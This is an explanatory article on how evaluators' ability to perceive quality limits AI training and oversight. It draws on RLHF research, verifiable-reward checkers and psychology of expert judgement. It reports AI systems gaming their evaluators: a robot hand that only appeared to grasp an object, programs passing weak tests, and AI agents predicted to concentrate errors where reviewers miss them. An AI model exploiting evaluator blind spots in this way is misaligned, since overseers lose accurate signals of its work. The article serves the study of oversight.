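# How an evaluator's ability to perceive quality limits AI oversight

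## What does it mean for an evaluator to limit training?

Developers train most current AI systems partly on judgements of what the systems produce. An evaluator, which may be a person, another model or a program, scores outputs, and training makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more common. The model being trained is called the policy, and the scores or preferences it is trained to increase are called the reward signal. If the evaluator cannot detect a difference in quality between two outputs, the reward signal does not reflect that difference, and training cannot favour the better output on that basis.

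In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team trained simulated robots on human raters' judgements of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters were looking at a flat image with few clues to depth. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters estimate distance. The robot could have learned this without planning to deceive anyone, because movements that looked like a grasp earned reward and training made them more frequent.

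### Training on human comparisons

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) set out the modern form of RLHF, and by 2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning large language models, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). RLHF has three steps, which developers repeat in a loop.

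A rater compares two samples of the policy's behaviour. In the 2017 experiments, the samples were clips of one to two seconds, and raters typically took three to five seconds to respond. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the data. For a chatbot, the samples are usually two versions of a conversation.

The next step fits a reward model, which predicts the raters' judgements and scores outputs in their place. It gives each sample a number *r*, and the fitting procedure adjusts these numbers until the gap between them predicts the choice:

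P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Equal scores predict an even split, and a score 2 points higher for A predicts that raters choose A about 88% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and chess Elo ratings use the same idea. In the final step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is needed because human judgement is scarce. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, a rater supplied about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model had to extrapolate from those comparisons to everything the rater never saw. What the rater could perceive therefore affected training only through the comparisons, and the rest of the training depended on them. OpenAI acknowledged that the algorithm's performance is "only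 as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about which behaviours look correct.

The 2017 method allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however large the difference between the clips. This is a reasonable model of lapses in attention, but it does not fit the robot hand, where the same misleading picture could produce the same mistake repeatedly.

### Automatic checks and their errors

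In mathematics and programming, a cheaper evaluator is often available. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program usually does the scoring. The policy writes several answers to the same problem. A checker compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs generated code against a set of tests, and awards 1 or 0. Training compares each reward with the group's average and makes the above-average answers more likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that group.

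The method needs no human annotation, and many researchers have assumed that it is difficult to game. But a checker also detects only some differences. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. One attempt starts its running maximum at zero and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. This works for any list with a positive number in it, but wrongly returns zero for a list such as −5, −2, −9. If the tests contain only positive numbers, the program passes.

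That is a false positive: a bad output that the evaluator approves. A false negative is a good output that the evaluator rejects, for instance a correct program that prints a stray space after its answer when the checker compares text character by character. (Researchers often fold the two error rates into one figure, Youden's index, the share of good outputs approved minus the share of bad outputs approved.)

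The effect of an evaluator's errors on training also depends on whether they are random or systematic. A random error does not depend on any feature of the output except whether it is good or bad. If the testing machine failed one correct program in twenty, whatever the code looked like, those false negatives would be random. A systematic error recurs whenever the output has a certain feature. For example, the program that starts from zero will pass the weak tests every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw this distinction because the policy cannot change the rate of random errors but can learn to trigger or avoid systematic ones. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate during training.

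Hidden bugs of this kind occur in test suites that people train on. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks with about 3 tests each, alongside an extended version with about 105. The small suite accepts the same wrong programs whenever they appear, so the error does not average out as random noise would. While one model was training on it, the small suite rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger one rejected. Zhang audited all of them but confirmed a bug in slightly under half, so rejection by a stricter checker does not by itself prove that a program is wrong.

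### Careless raters, raters with other aims, and raters who cannot tell

Raters approve bad outputs for different reasons. Some do not care enough to look closely, and Casper and colleagues point out that paying raters per example gives them a reason to cut corners. Others have different aims from the developer's. They may be politically biased or, in the worst case, try to poison the data. Still others are attentive and share the developer's aims, but cannot tell that anything is wrong with the output.

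Perception is the limit on training only when raters are unable to see the quality they are judging. Better pay and spot checks may reduce carelessness, and better recruitment and instructions may align raters' aims, but neither would have helped anyone see depth in a flat image. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a more current example in which a model writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

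Researchers disagree about how far an evaluator's inability can be overcome. Casper and colleagues class the robot hand as a case of partial observability, where the rater does not receive all the relevant information, and they consider that problem tractable. The white lines support this view. Other tasks are hard to evaluate even with full information and plenty of time, and Casper and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that no improvement within the method will remove it.

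The boundary between carelessness and inability is blurred. A rater who misses a floating hand after spending four seconds on a clip might have noticed it in forty. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models attention as a scarce resource that evaluators ration. On that account, the two failings differ mainly in degree, since in both cases the rater judges without the relevant information. The distinction is still useful in practice because it indicates whether to offer the rater more time and money or a better view of the clip.

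### Resolution, and the difference between dim and wrong

The resolution of the reward signal is the smallest difference in quality that the judgements reliably register. For example, a weak test suite gives the same reward to a correct program and to one that fails on negative numbers. Once a policy writes only these two kinds of program, all the answers in each group get the same reward, so learning stops, and the reward does not favour programs without the bug.

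With comparisons, poor resolution is harder to spot. Xing observes that a pair of outputs can be hard to judge because the two are close in quality, or because a large difference between them is hidden. Raters split almost evenly in both situations, and a standard reward model interprets an even split as near-equal quality. Xing describes the judgement with a small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula:

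log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would find after full deliberation. The multiplier β determines how much of that difference affects the rater's choice, and η represents everything else that influences the choice, such as the order or format of the answers.

Some invented numbers show how the two terms differ. Suppose A is better than B by Δ = 2. A rater with β = 1 and η = 0 picks A about 88% of the time. If β falls to 0.1, the rater perceives the difference only weakly and picks A 55% of the time, but enough votes would still reveal the preference for A. Now suppose that B is longer and more confident in tone, and that this adds an η of −1. With β still at 0.1, the rater picks A only 31% of the time, and collecting more votes of the same kind makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

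*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that AI judges can become less able to tell better answers from worse ones without becoming biased. The experiment applied increasingly strict corrections to the judges' tendency to favour answers with citations. In one set of pairs, both answers reached the correct result, but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. People called only 9% of these pairs ties. The strictest correction removed the judges' bias, but also most of their ability to see the difference. Claude and DeepSeek models chose the better answer in just 11 to 15% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 in 2%. They almost never chose the worse answer, and called nearly all the remaining pairs ties.

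One way to tell whether an evaluator merely has trouble perceiving quality or has a worse problem is to look at how far apart the two outputs are in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a reversed verdict is expected and does little damage to a ranking when the outputs are similar in quality, but is strong evidence that the judge is at fault when they are far apart.

Training can also turn an evaluator who perceives quality weakly into one who misjudges it, and the robot hand is arguably an example. Raters could tell little about distance from the camera in a flat image (in Xing's terms, β was close to zero for depth), so they relied on whether the hand and object overlapped in the picture. Overlap is normally a fair sign of a grasp, but it stopped being one once training optimised for it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same for research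 done by AI agents, with optimisation concentrating their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Early statements of the problem

The worry was at first about the evaluator's time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed it under the name scalable oversight, with an office-cleaning robot as the example. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect every training example for hours, so training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. The user is able to judge the work but lacks the time. The paper discusses limits on perception separately, in its section on reward hacking, where a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes.

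By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the cost of evaluation to the evaluator's ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. They used an experimental design called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model with more relevant knowledge than they have, and experts check the result only at the end. By design, the non-experts share the experimenters' aims and lack only skill or knowledge, so bad ratings caused by inability can be studied separately from those with other causes. In a simplified trial, participants working alone answered 57% of a set of specialised exam questions correctly, against an estimated 90% for experts. They did better when they could consult a chat model, but they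 sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident because they had little way to check them.

Two years later, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that paid raters could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good. Leike expected this to change, and described experiments in weak-to-strong supervision, which train a more capable model on a less capable model's labels, as a way to study what happens when raters can no longer tell.

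In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that much of the uncertainty in AI safety is about people. Human judges have biases, gaps in their knowledge and a limited capacity for reasoning, and advanced systems may give them answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are not obvious. A system can do this without intending to deceive, because if it learns from human approval, it may have no notion of truth apart from that approval. Irving and Askell wanted experiments to test how well people judge without training, whether practice improves their judgment, and whether skill in one field carries over to another. They found some encouragement in research on forecasting, where certain amateurs had outperformed many professionals for years, using methods that improved with careful practice.

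## When is expert judgement reliable?

Psychologists have studied some of Irving and Askell's questions about human judges since the 1950s, mostly by observing professionals such as doctors, auditors and weather forecasters. For decades they reached conflicting answers. Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions served them well. The two expected to disagree, but over several years of working together they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the task is predictable enough and the expert has had an adequate chance to learn which cues predict which outcomes.

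### Two traditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experts at work. In the 1980s Klein and colleagues looked at how fire company commanders choose a course of action under time pressure. The commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they saw a problem. More than a decade of experience had given them a stock of patterns, so their first idea was usually good enough.

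Nurses in neonatal intensive care could also tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, researchers wrote a training programme for new staff.

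Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, is more sceptical of expert judgement. One of its founding texts is a 1954 monograph in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read Meehl in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The interviews and field tests gave him a strong feeling that he knew how each candidate would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet the feeling did not fade. Kahneman later called this the illusion of validity.

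### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Researchers in both traditions accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse recognises that an infant is sick in much the same way as anyone recognises that a friend is tired. Recognition can work only if the situation contains valid cues and the person has learned them.

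Kahneman and Klein call an environment high-validity if observable cues have a stable relationship to outcomes. There are probably signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but a company's public accounts probably don't show that its share price is about to rise, because traders who saw a sign would already have bought the shares and pushed up the price. They put long-range political forecasting in the same category as stock picking. As an example, they ask readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which would have greatly changed the twentieth century in ways nobody can specify.

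An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. A poker player can make the right bet and lose the hand, but good bets pay off over many hands, so players can learn to recognise them.

Learning the cues takes practice with quick, clear feedback. The amount of practice needed varies widely. By one estimate, chess masters need 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats from far fewer than thousands of examples. Experts can also face situations their experience doesn't cover. A fire commander who has seen hundreds of house fires may have no pattern to draw on when a skyscraper's structural supports have lost their heat shielding.

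Sometimes feedback is plentiful but teaches the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such settings wicked environments. The best-known example involves an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of them then fell ill because he had infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill at diagnosis.

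Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe managers who see how the people they hire turn out but never see how the rejected candidates would have done, so their false negatives stay hidden. A manager who hires only graduates of elite universities could do so for thirty years without finding out whether the degree predicts job performance.

People can learn cues from others as well as from their own mistakes. Medical students learn the results of thousands of past studies before they begin to see patients. Larrick and Feiler see this collective learning as a way around poor personal feedback, because a profession can run controlled tests that no individual could. But a profession can also pass on its errors, as doctors did for centuries with bloodletting.

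### Professions and tasks

The psychologist James Shanteau had already suggested in *Competence in experts* (1992) that the two traditions disagreed because they studied different kinds of work. He observed that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static subjects such as physics.

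In the studies that Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Shanteau linked the difference to features of their tasks:

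| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | the thing they judge keeps changing |
| they judge objects | they judge behaviour |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| similar tasks recur | each task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
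| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can break the problem into parts | they have to judge it whole |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

These features tend to occur together, so the lists cannot show which of them matters most. A field can also move from the right-hand column towards the left by developing better tests and instruments.

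Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, the one of professions whose experts judge well and the one of professions whose experts judge poorly. Auditors may be skilled with hard data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skill at some tasks and not others fractionated expertise, and they think it is the norm among professionals. Financial analysts may be able to judge a firm's commercial prospects but not whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

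A job title is weak evidence that someone can perceive a particular kind of quality. Success at one task may also make an expert overconfident about another, and neither the expert nor an onlooker can easily tell where the expertise stops applying.

Irving and Askell asked whether skill at judging carries over from one field to another, and mostly it does not. After a glance at a board from a real game, chess masters remember it far better than novices do, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a task with the same logical structure as one they were good at, but in an unfamiliar context, and the experts did much worse. They had apparently learned to respond to familiar cues without understanding the principle that made those cues useful.

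### Separating the task's limits from the judge's

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, provides a way to measure how much of an expert's inaccuracy comes from the task and how much from the expert. Suppose an interviewer rates job applicants using three cues: a test score, years of experience and references. The employer hires them all and later records how well each one performs. A statistician then fits two weighted sums of the cues, one to predict performance and the other to predict the interviewer's ratings. The following equation connects them:

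r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the ratings and actual performance.
- R_e, environmental predictability, is the correlation between performance and the weighted sum that best predicts it.
- R_s, consistency, is the correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the interviewer gives the cues the right relative weights.
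- C is the correlation between the parts of performance and of the ratings that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the interviewer notices something useful that is missing from the list of cues.

Some invented numbers, with C set to zero, show how the terms interact:

| Case | G | R_e | R_s | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interviewer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
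| Same weights, perfect consistency | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Ideal weights, same consistency | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Ideal weights, perfect consistency | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| The same interviewer, less predictable job | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

R_e is a property of the task. When C is zero, even a flawless interviewer cannot do better than 0.8 for this job or 0.3 for the less predictable one. G and R_s are properties of the judge. Averaging several interviewers' ratings would remove much of the inconsistency that lowers R_s, but it would not correct a wrong weight that they all share, which lowers G.

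The limit set by R_e applies only to the listed cues. Adding a new cue can raise that limit, as the white lines did for the people rating OpenAI's robot hand.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 works, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements. Average achievement was 0.55, with predictability at 0.79, consistency at 0.80 and matching at 0.81. Across tasks, achievement correlated more strongly with matching than with predictability, so judges often fell well short of what the task allowed. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and also reports fairly high average achievement.

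Matching was also worse when judges had more cues to consider, averaging 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Most of the tasks came from laboratories, where researchers often used only a few unrelated cues, so the overall averages may overstate how well judges do on messier problems.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts had no clear advantage over novices in accuracy. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, they found that experts were more consistent in how they weighted each piece of information, but that their weights were no closer to the ideal ones.

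### When a formula beats the judge

A weighted sum that reproduces a judge's ratings can also be used to judge new cases. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tried this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who decided from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The data covered 861 patients who had been diagnosed independently. Goldberg estimated the weight that each clinician gave to each of 11 test scales, then compared the clinician with the resulting model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

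The models had no information that the clinicians lacked. They did better because they applied the same policy every time, whereas people often reach different conclusions about the same case on different days. In the lens equation, replacing a judge with a model sets R_s to 1, which raises the first term to G × R_e but eliminates the second. A model of the interviewer would gain 0.11 from consistency and lose 0.36 × C, so it would outperform the interviewer unless C were above about 0.31.

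Karelaia and Hogarth estimated the average accuracy of such models at 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. The models' advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts. Experts' judgements had a higher C than novices', which suggests that experts used information or combinations of cues that a simple weighted sum leaves out. However, only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and Karelaia and Hogarth estimated the models' accuracy from past data without testing them on new cases.

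A formula can also be fitted directly to outcomes, as in the studies that Meehl reviewed.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, on subjects ranging from throat infections to job turnover. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

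These results are strong evidence that people combine weak cues poorly. But most of the tasks were noisy, and the formulas often got them wrong too. The studies also did not show clinicians overlooking highly valid cues. Kahneman and Klein think such a finding is unlikely, because people usually discover simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback.

Finding the cues is itself a skill. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Trainee doctors did better if they first read a list of the features in the picture, but dermatologists and family practitioners did worse. Apparently the list interfered with the experienced doctors' own way of finding the features that mattered.

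A formula also needs adequate variables, a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome or quality being judged, and conditions stable enough that it doesn't go out of date. Many tasks don't meet these requirements. A bank can build a formula for loans because it eventually learns who defaulted.

### Confidence and calibration

If experts knew which of their judgements were sound, their errors would do less harm, because other people could ignore the doubtful ones. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge is right on 90% of the occasions when they claim to be 90% sure. The table shows three patterns:

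| Stated confidence | Well calibrated: share correct | Overconfident: share correct | Underconfident: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 53% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% | 61% | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 97% |

Most of these figures are invented, but two in the bottom row come from research. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. But when American meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

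Weather forecasters make similar predictions every day and find out within about 24 hours whether they were right. Medicine is also fairly predictable, but physicians often get worse feedback. An emergency doctor sees how a patient responds at first but may never hear what happened later. Even if the doctor does hear, other treatment and the patient's own behaviour may have affected the result. The patients who come back are also not a representative sample of those discharged. Physicians can therefore gain years of experience without the steady correction that forecasters receive.

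Difficulty also affects how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described what is now called the hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and may be underconfident on easy ones. As questions get harder, confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. A judge who seems well calibrated on routine cases may therefore be badly overconfident on difficult ones, where signs of doubt would be most useful.

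Judgement can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Similarly, an evaluator who always gives each of two answers a 50% chance of being better may be calibrated while detecting no difference in quality.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is reliable. According to Kahneman and Klein, an intuition that comes from skill feels the same as one that comes from a mental shortcut. They give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her university grades, most people immediately think of a grade average about as impressive as her early reading. They are answering the easier question of how precocious she was, and early reading is only weakly related to university grades.

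Confidence also depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. Several weak pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion can make a judge very sure of it. Kahneman and Klein recommend assessing a judgement by the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning in it, rather than by the judge's confidence.

### Later tests and objections

That advice is hard to follow if nobody knows how valid the environment is, as political forecasting illustrates. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports Philip Tetlock's study of 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They made 82,361 predictions, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*. The experts barely did better than someone who assigned equal probabilities to the three possible outcomes of each question, although they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

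Kahneman and Klein inferred from the consistent failure of Tetlock's experts that the task was impossible. This reasoning risks being circular, because if poor performance is the evidence that an environment has low validity, low validity cannot also independently explain the poor performance. Econlib (2005) also objected that Tetlock's study left out questions that experts would have considered too easy to be worth asking. On that view, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about disputed matters but said little about the settled knowledge of their fields.

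*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a later study, found some skill in long-range forecasting, so "impossible" is too strong. The study scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. It covered subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Validity can evidently differ between questions in the same field, just as skill can differ between parts of an auditor's job.

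*The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues that experts' advantage should be greatest on moderately structured problems. Novices can solve a fully structured problem by following the steps, and experts can make little use of their knowledge on a problem with no structure. In an experiment on a moderately structured problem, experts made more accurate judgements than novices and used fewer but more informative pieces of evidence.

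Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found that being a skilled performer can make someone a less accurate judge of beginners in a competition. They suggest that people judge things against the level they are used to, so an expert accustomed to excellent performances may have trouble telling a poor one from a slightly better one. If so, an evaluator can know a great deal about a subject and still struggle to distinguish work within the range of quality they are asked to judge.

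The evidence on feedback is the hardest to reconcile with the two-condition account. Kahneman and Klein say that learners need to find out quickly and clearly how their judgements turned out. But when Karelaia and Hogarth compared studies in which people practised a task, they found no evidence that learning the outcomes improved performance. Telling people how much weight they had given each cue did not help either. People did improve when they were given information about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome.

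The experiments averaged only about 100 practice trials, so they do not rule out the slower learning that nurses and fire commanders do over years. But they suggest that marking judgements right or wrong may achieve little in the short run. An interviewer who learns that a promising recruit has failed still does not know whether to blame the test score, the references or bad luck.

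## Do people who rate AI outputs work under those conditions?

Mostly they do not, though much depends on the question they have to answer. Checking whether a program runs comes close to what Kahneman and Klein call a high-validity environment, while judging whether a research plan is sound is much further from it.

| Condition | Does this program run? | Is this research plan sound? |
|---|---|---|
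| Valid cues | Running the program answers the question, and error messages often point to the fault | Readers can check the logic and methods, but success also depends on facts nobody knows yet |
| Practice | A rater can try dozens of programs in a day | Reading one plan properly may take hours |
| Feedback | Arrives in seconds | Arrives after months, if anyone carries out the plan |
| Calibration | A rater can guess, run the program and compare | A rater rarely has enough finished cases to compare with |

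Feedback on research plans is also ambiguous. A sound plan can fail through bad luck or careless work, and nobody carries out the plans that reviewers reject.

Code loses its advantage when the question is whether a program is secure or whether other people will be able to maintain it, because the answer may not become clear for months or years.

### Time and training

Raters often have only a few minutes for each item. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, compared two answers to a question about a video, with the differences underlined for them. The median time was 7 to 11 minutes. Contractors who rated Google's Bard chatbot in 2023 sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Under Google's guidelines, they did not need to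 do a rigorous fact check.

Training can be brief too. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people judged whether AI agents' responses leaked private information or left out something necessary. They read guidelines and worked through one practice example, then judged six items per assignment.

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, including raters, content moderators and writers, for their 2025 report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those whose employers set an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented.

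The median respondent had been with their employer for one year, long enough to make thousands of judgements. The amount of practice may therefore matter less than whether raters learn which of their judgements were wrong.

Some raters also have to judge subjects they don't know. Google's contractor GlobalLogic used to let raters skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that in late 2024 GlobalLogic told them to rate the parts they understood instead of skipping these prompts, and to note that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, according to Android Authority.

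### Gold items

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) mentions two ways for developers to check ratings. They can measure how closely raters agree with one another, or with "gold" labels, which are answers the developers supply in advance. Developers can mix items that have gold labels in with ordinary ones to find raters who are careless or have misunderstood the task.

Gold items could also teach raters, if raters saw their mistakes. But a developer can write a reliable gold label only if someone can already tell whether the output is good. If the label is wrong, a rater who answers correctly is marked wrong.

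Developers often choose easy items as check questions. The *PlaylistEval* team made 10% of its samples trivial questions and discarded the ratings of any worker who failed the check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which had people match labels to quotations, took its check questions from the items on which earlier annotators had agreed most. For one collection of quotations, 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had agreed on each check question, although agreement on the task as a whole was only low to medium. Someone could therefore pass every check and still do poorly on the difficult items.

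A developer can make harder gold items by planting a bug in a correct program. Raters may then learn to find that kind of bug, but not kinds the developer never thought to plant.

*PrivacyAlign* tried another form of feedback. Immediately after submitting a judgement, the annotator saw an AI-written comparison that listed the pieces of information in each response and noted which appeared in only one. The comparison could reveal something the annotator had overlooked, but it was only as reliable as the model that wrote it.

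### Feedback from the people who set the task

Raters can also learn from whoever commissioned the work. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. Seven worked for IBM, as the researchers did, and could message or call the researchers directly. The other forty worked for an outside firm, and all their questions and corrections went through an intermediary.

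Both groups created conversations with a chatbot that looks up documents. They asked it difficult questions and corrected its answers after checking them against the documents. This work is more involved than rating, but it requires some of the same judgement.

In a pilot, both groups produced conversations that were too easy, with only one or two corrected answers each. The researchers gave feedback, and the groups' results then diverged:

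| Average per conversation after the pilot | Direct contact | Through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Answers corrected | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 17.1 | 7.3 |

Much of the gap in the last two rows comes from differences in conversation length. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the conversations from the group with direct contact and 69% of those from the outside firm, even though the firm had already removed some of its own.

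This is weak evidence that direct feedback caused the difference. The IBM annotators were also the reviewers, so they were partly marking their own group's work. They also had more experience and received hourly pay, while the outside annotators earned money only for accepted conversations. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study.

Practice alone did not correct every misunderstanding. Among the outside annotators who answered a survey, three of the ten who had created more than 100 conversations still described the steps in the wrong order. All seven IBM annotators described them correctly.

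The researchers explained in their feedback what they wanted from a conversation. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, similar information about the task helped people, but learning only the outcomes did not. Such feedback can bring annotators up to the researchers' standard, but it can't reveal errors that the researchers miss.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Expert raters may not agree on what a good answer is, even with years of training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising and discussing their differences. They then separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using scales with a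 written description of each score.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which splits the variation in scores into three parts:

ICC = V_responses / (V_responses + V_raters + V_rest)

- V_responses is the variation that comes from differences between responses that the raters register in common.
- V_raters is the variation that comes from some raters being stricter than others overall.
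- V_rest is everything else, including disagreements about particular responses and simple slips.

An ICC of 1 would mean that all the variation came from the responses. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' highest ICC was 0.295, for active listening. Their lowest was 0.087, for how clearly a response explained the chatbot's limits, so less than 9% of the variation in those scores reflected shared judgements about the responses.

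Interviews explained much of this disagreement. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of responses a 2. Another required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and gave scores from 3 to 5. Both could presumably see whether a response included the reminder but disagreed about whether to require it, so the figure of 0.087 is poor evidence that psychiatrists cannot perceive what they are rating.

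The ICC may also overstate the problem for training that uses comparisons. A rater who gives low scores to everything can still pick the better of two responses, because the strictness applies equally to both. However, a rater who scores nearly everything as 2 barely distinguishes between responses on that factor and would probably call most pairs a tie.

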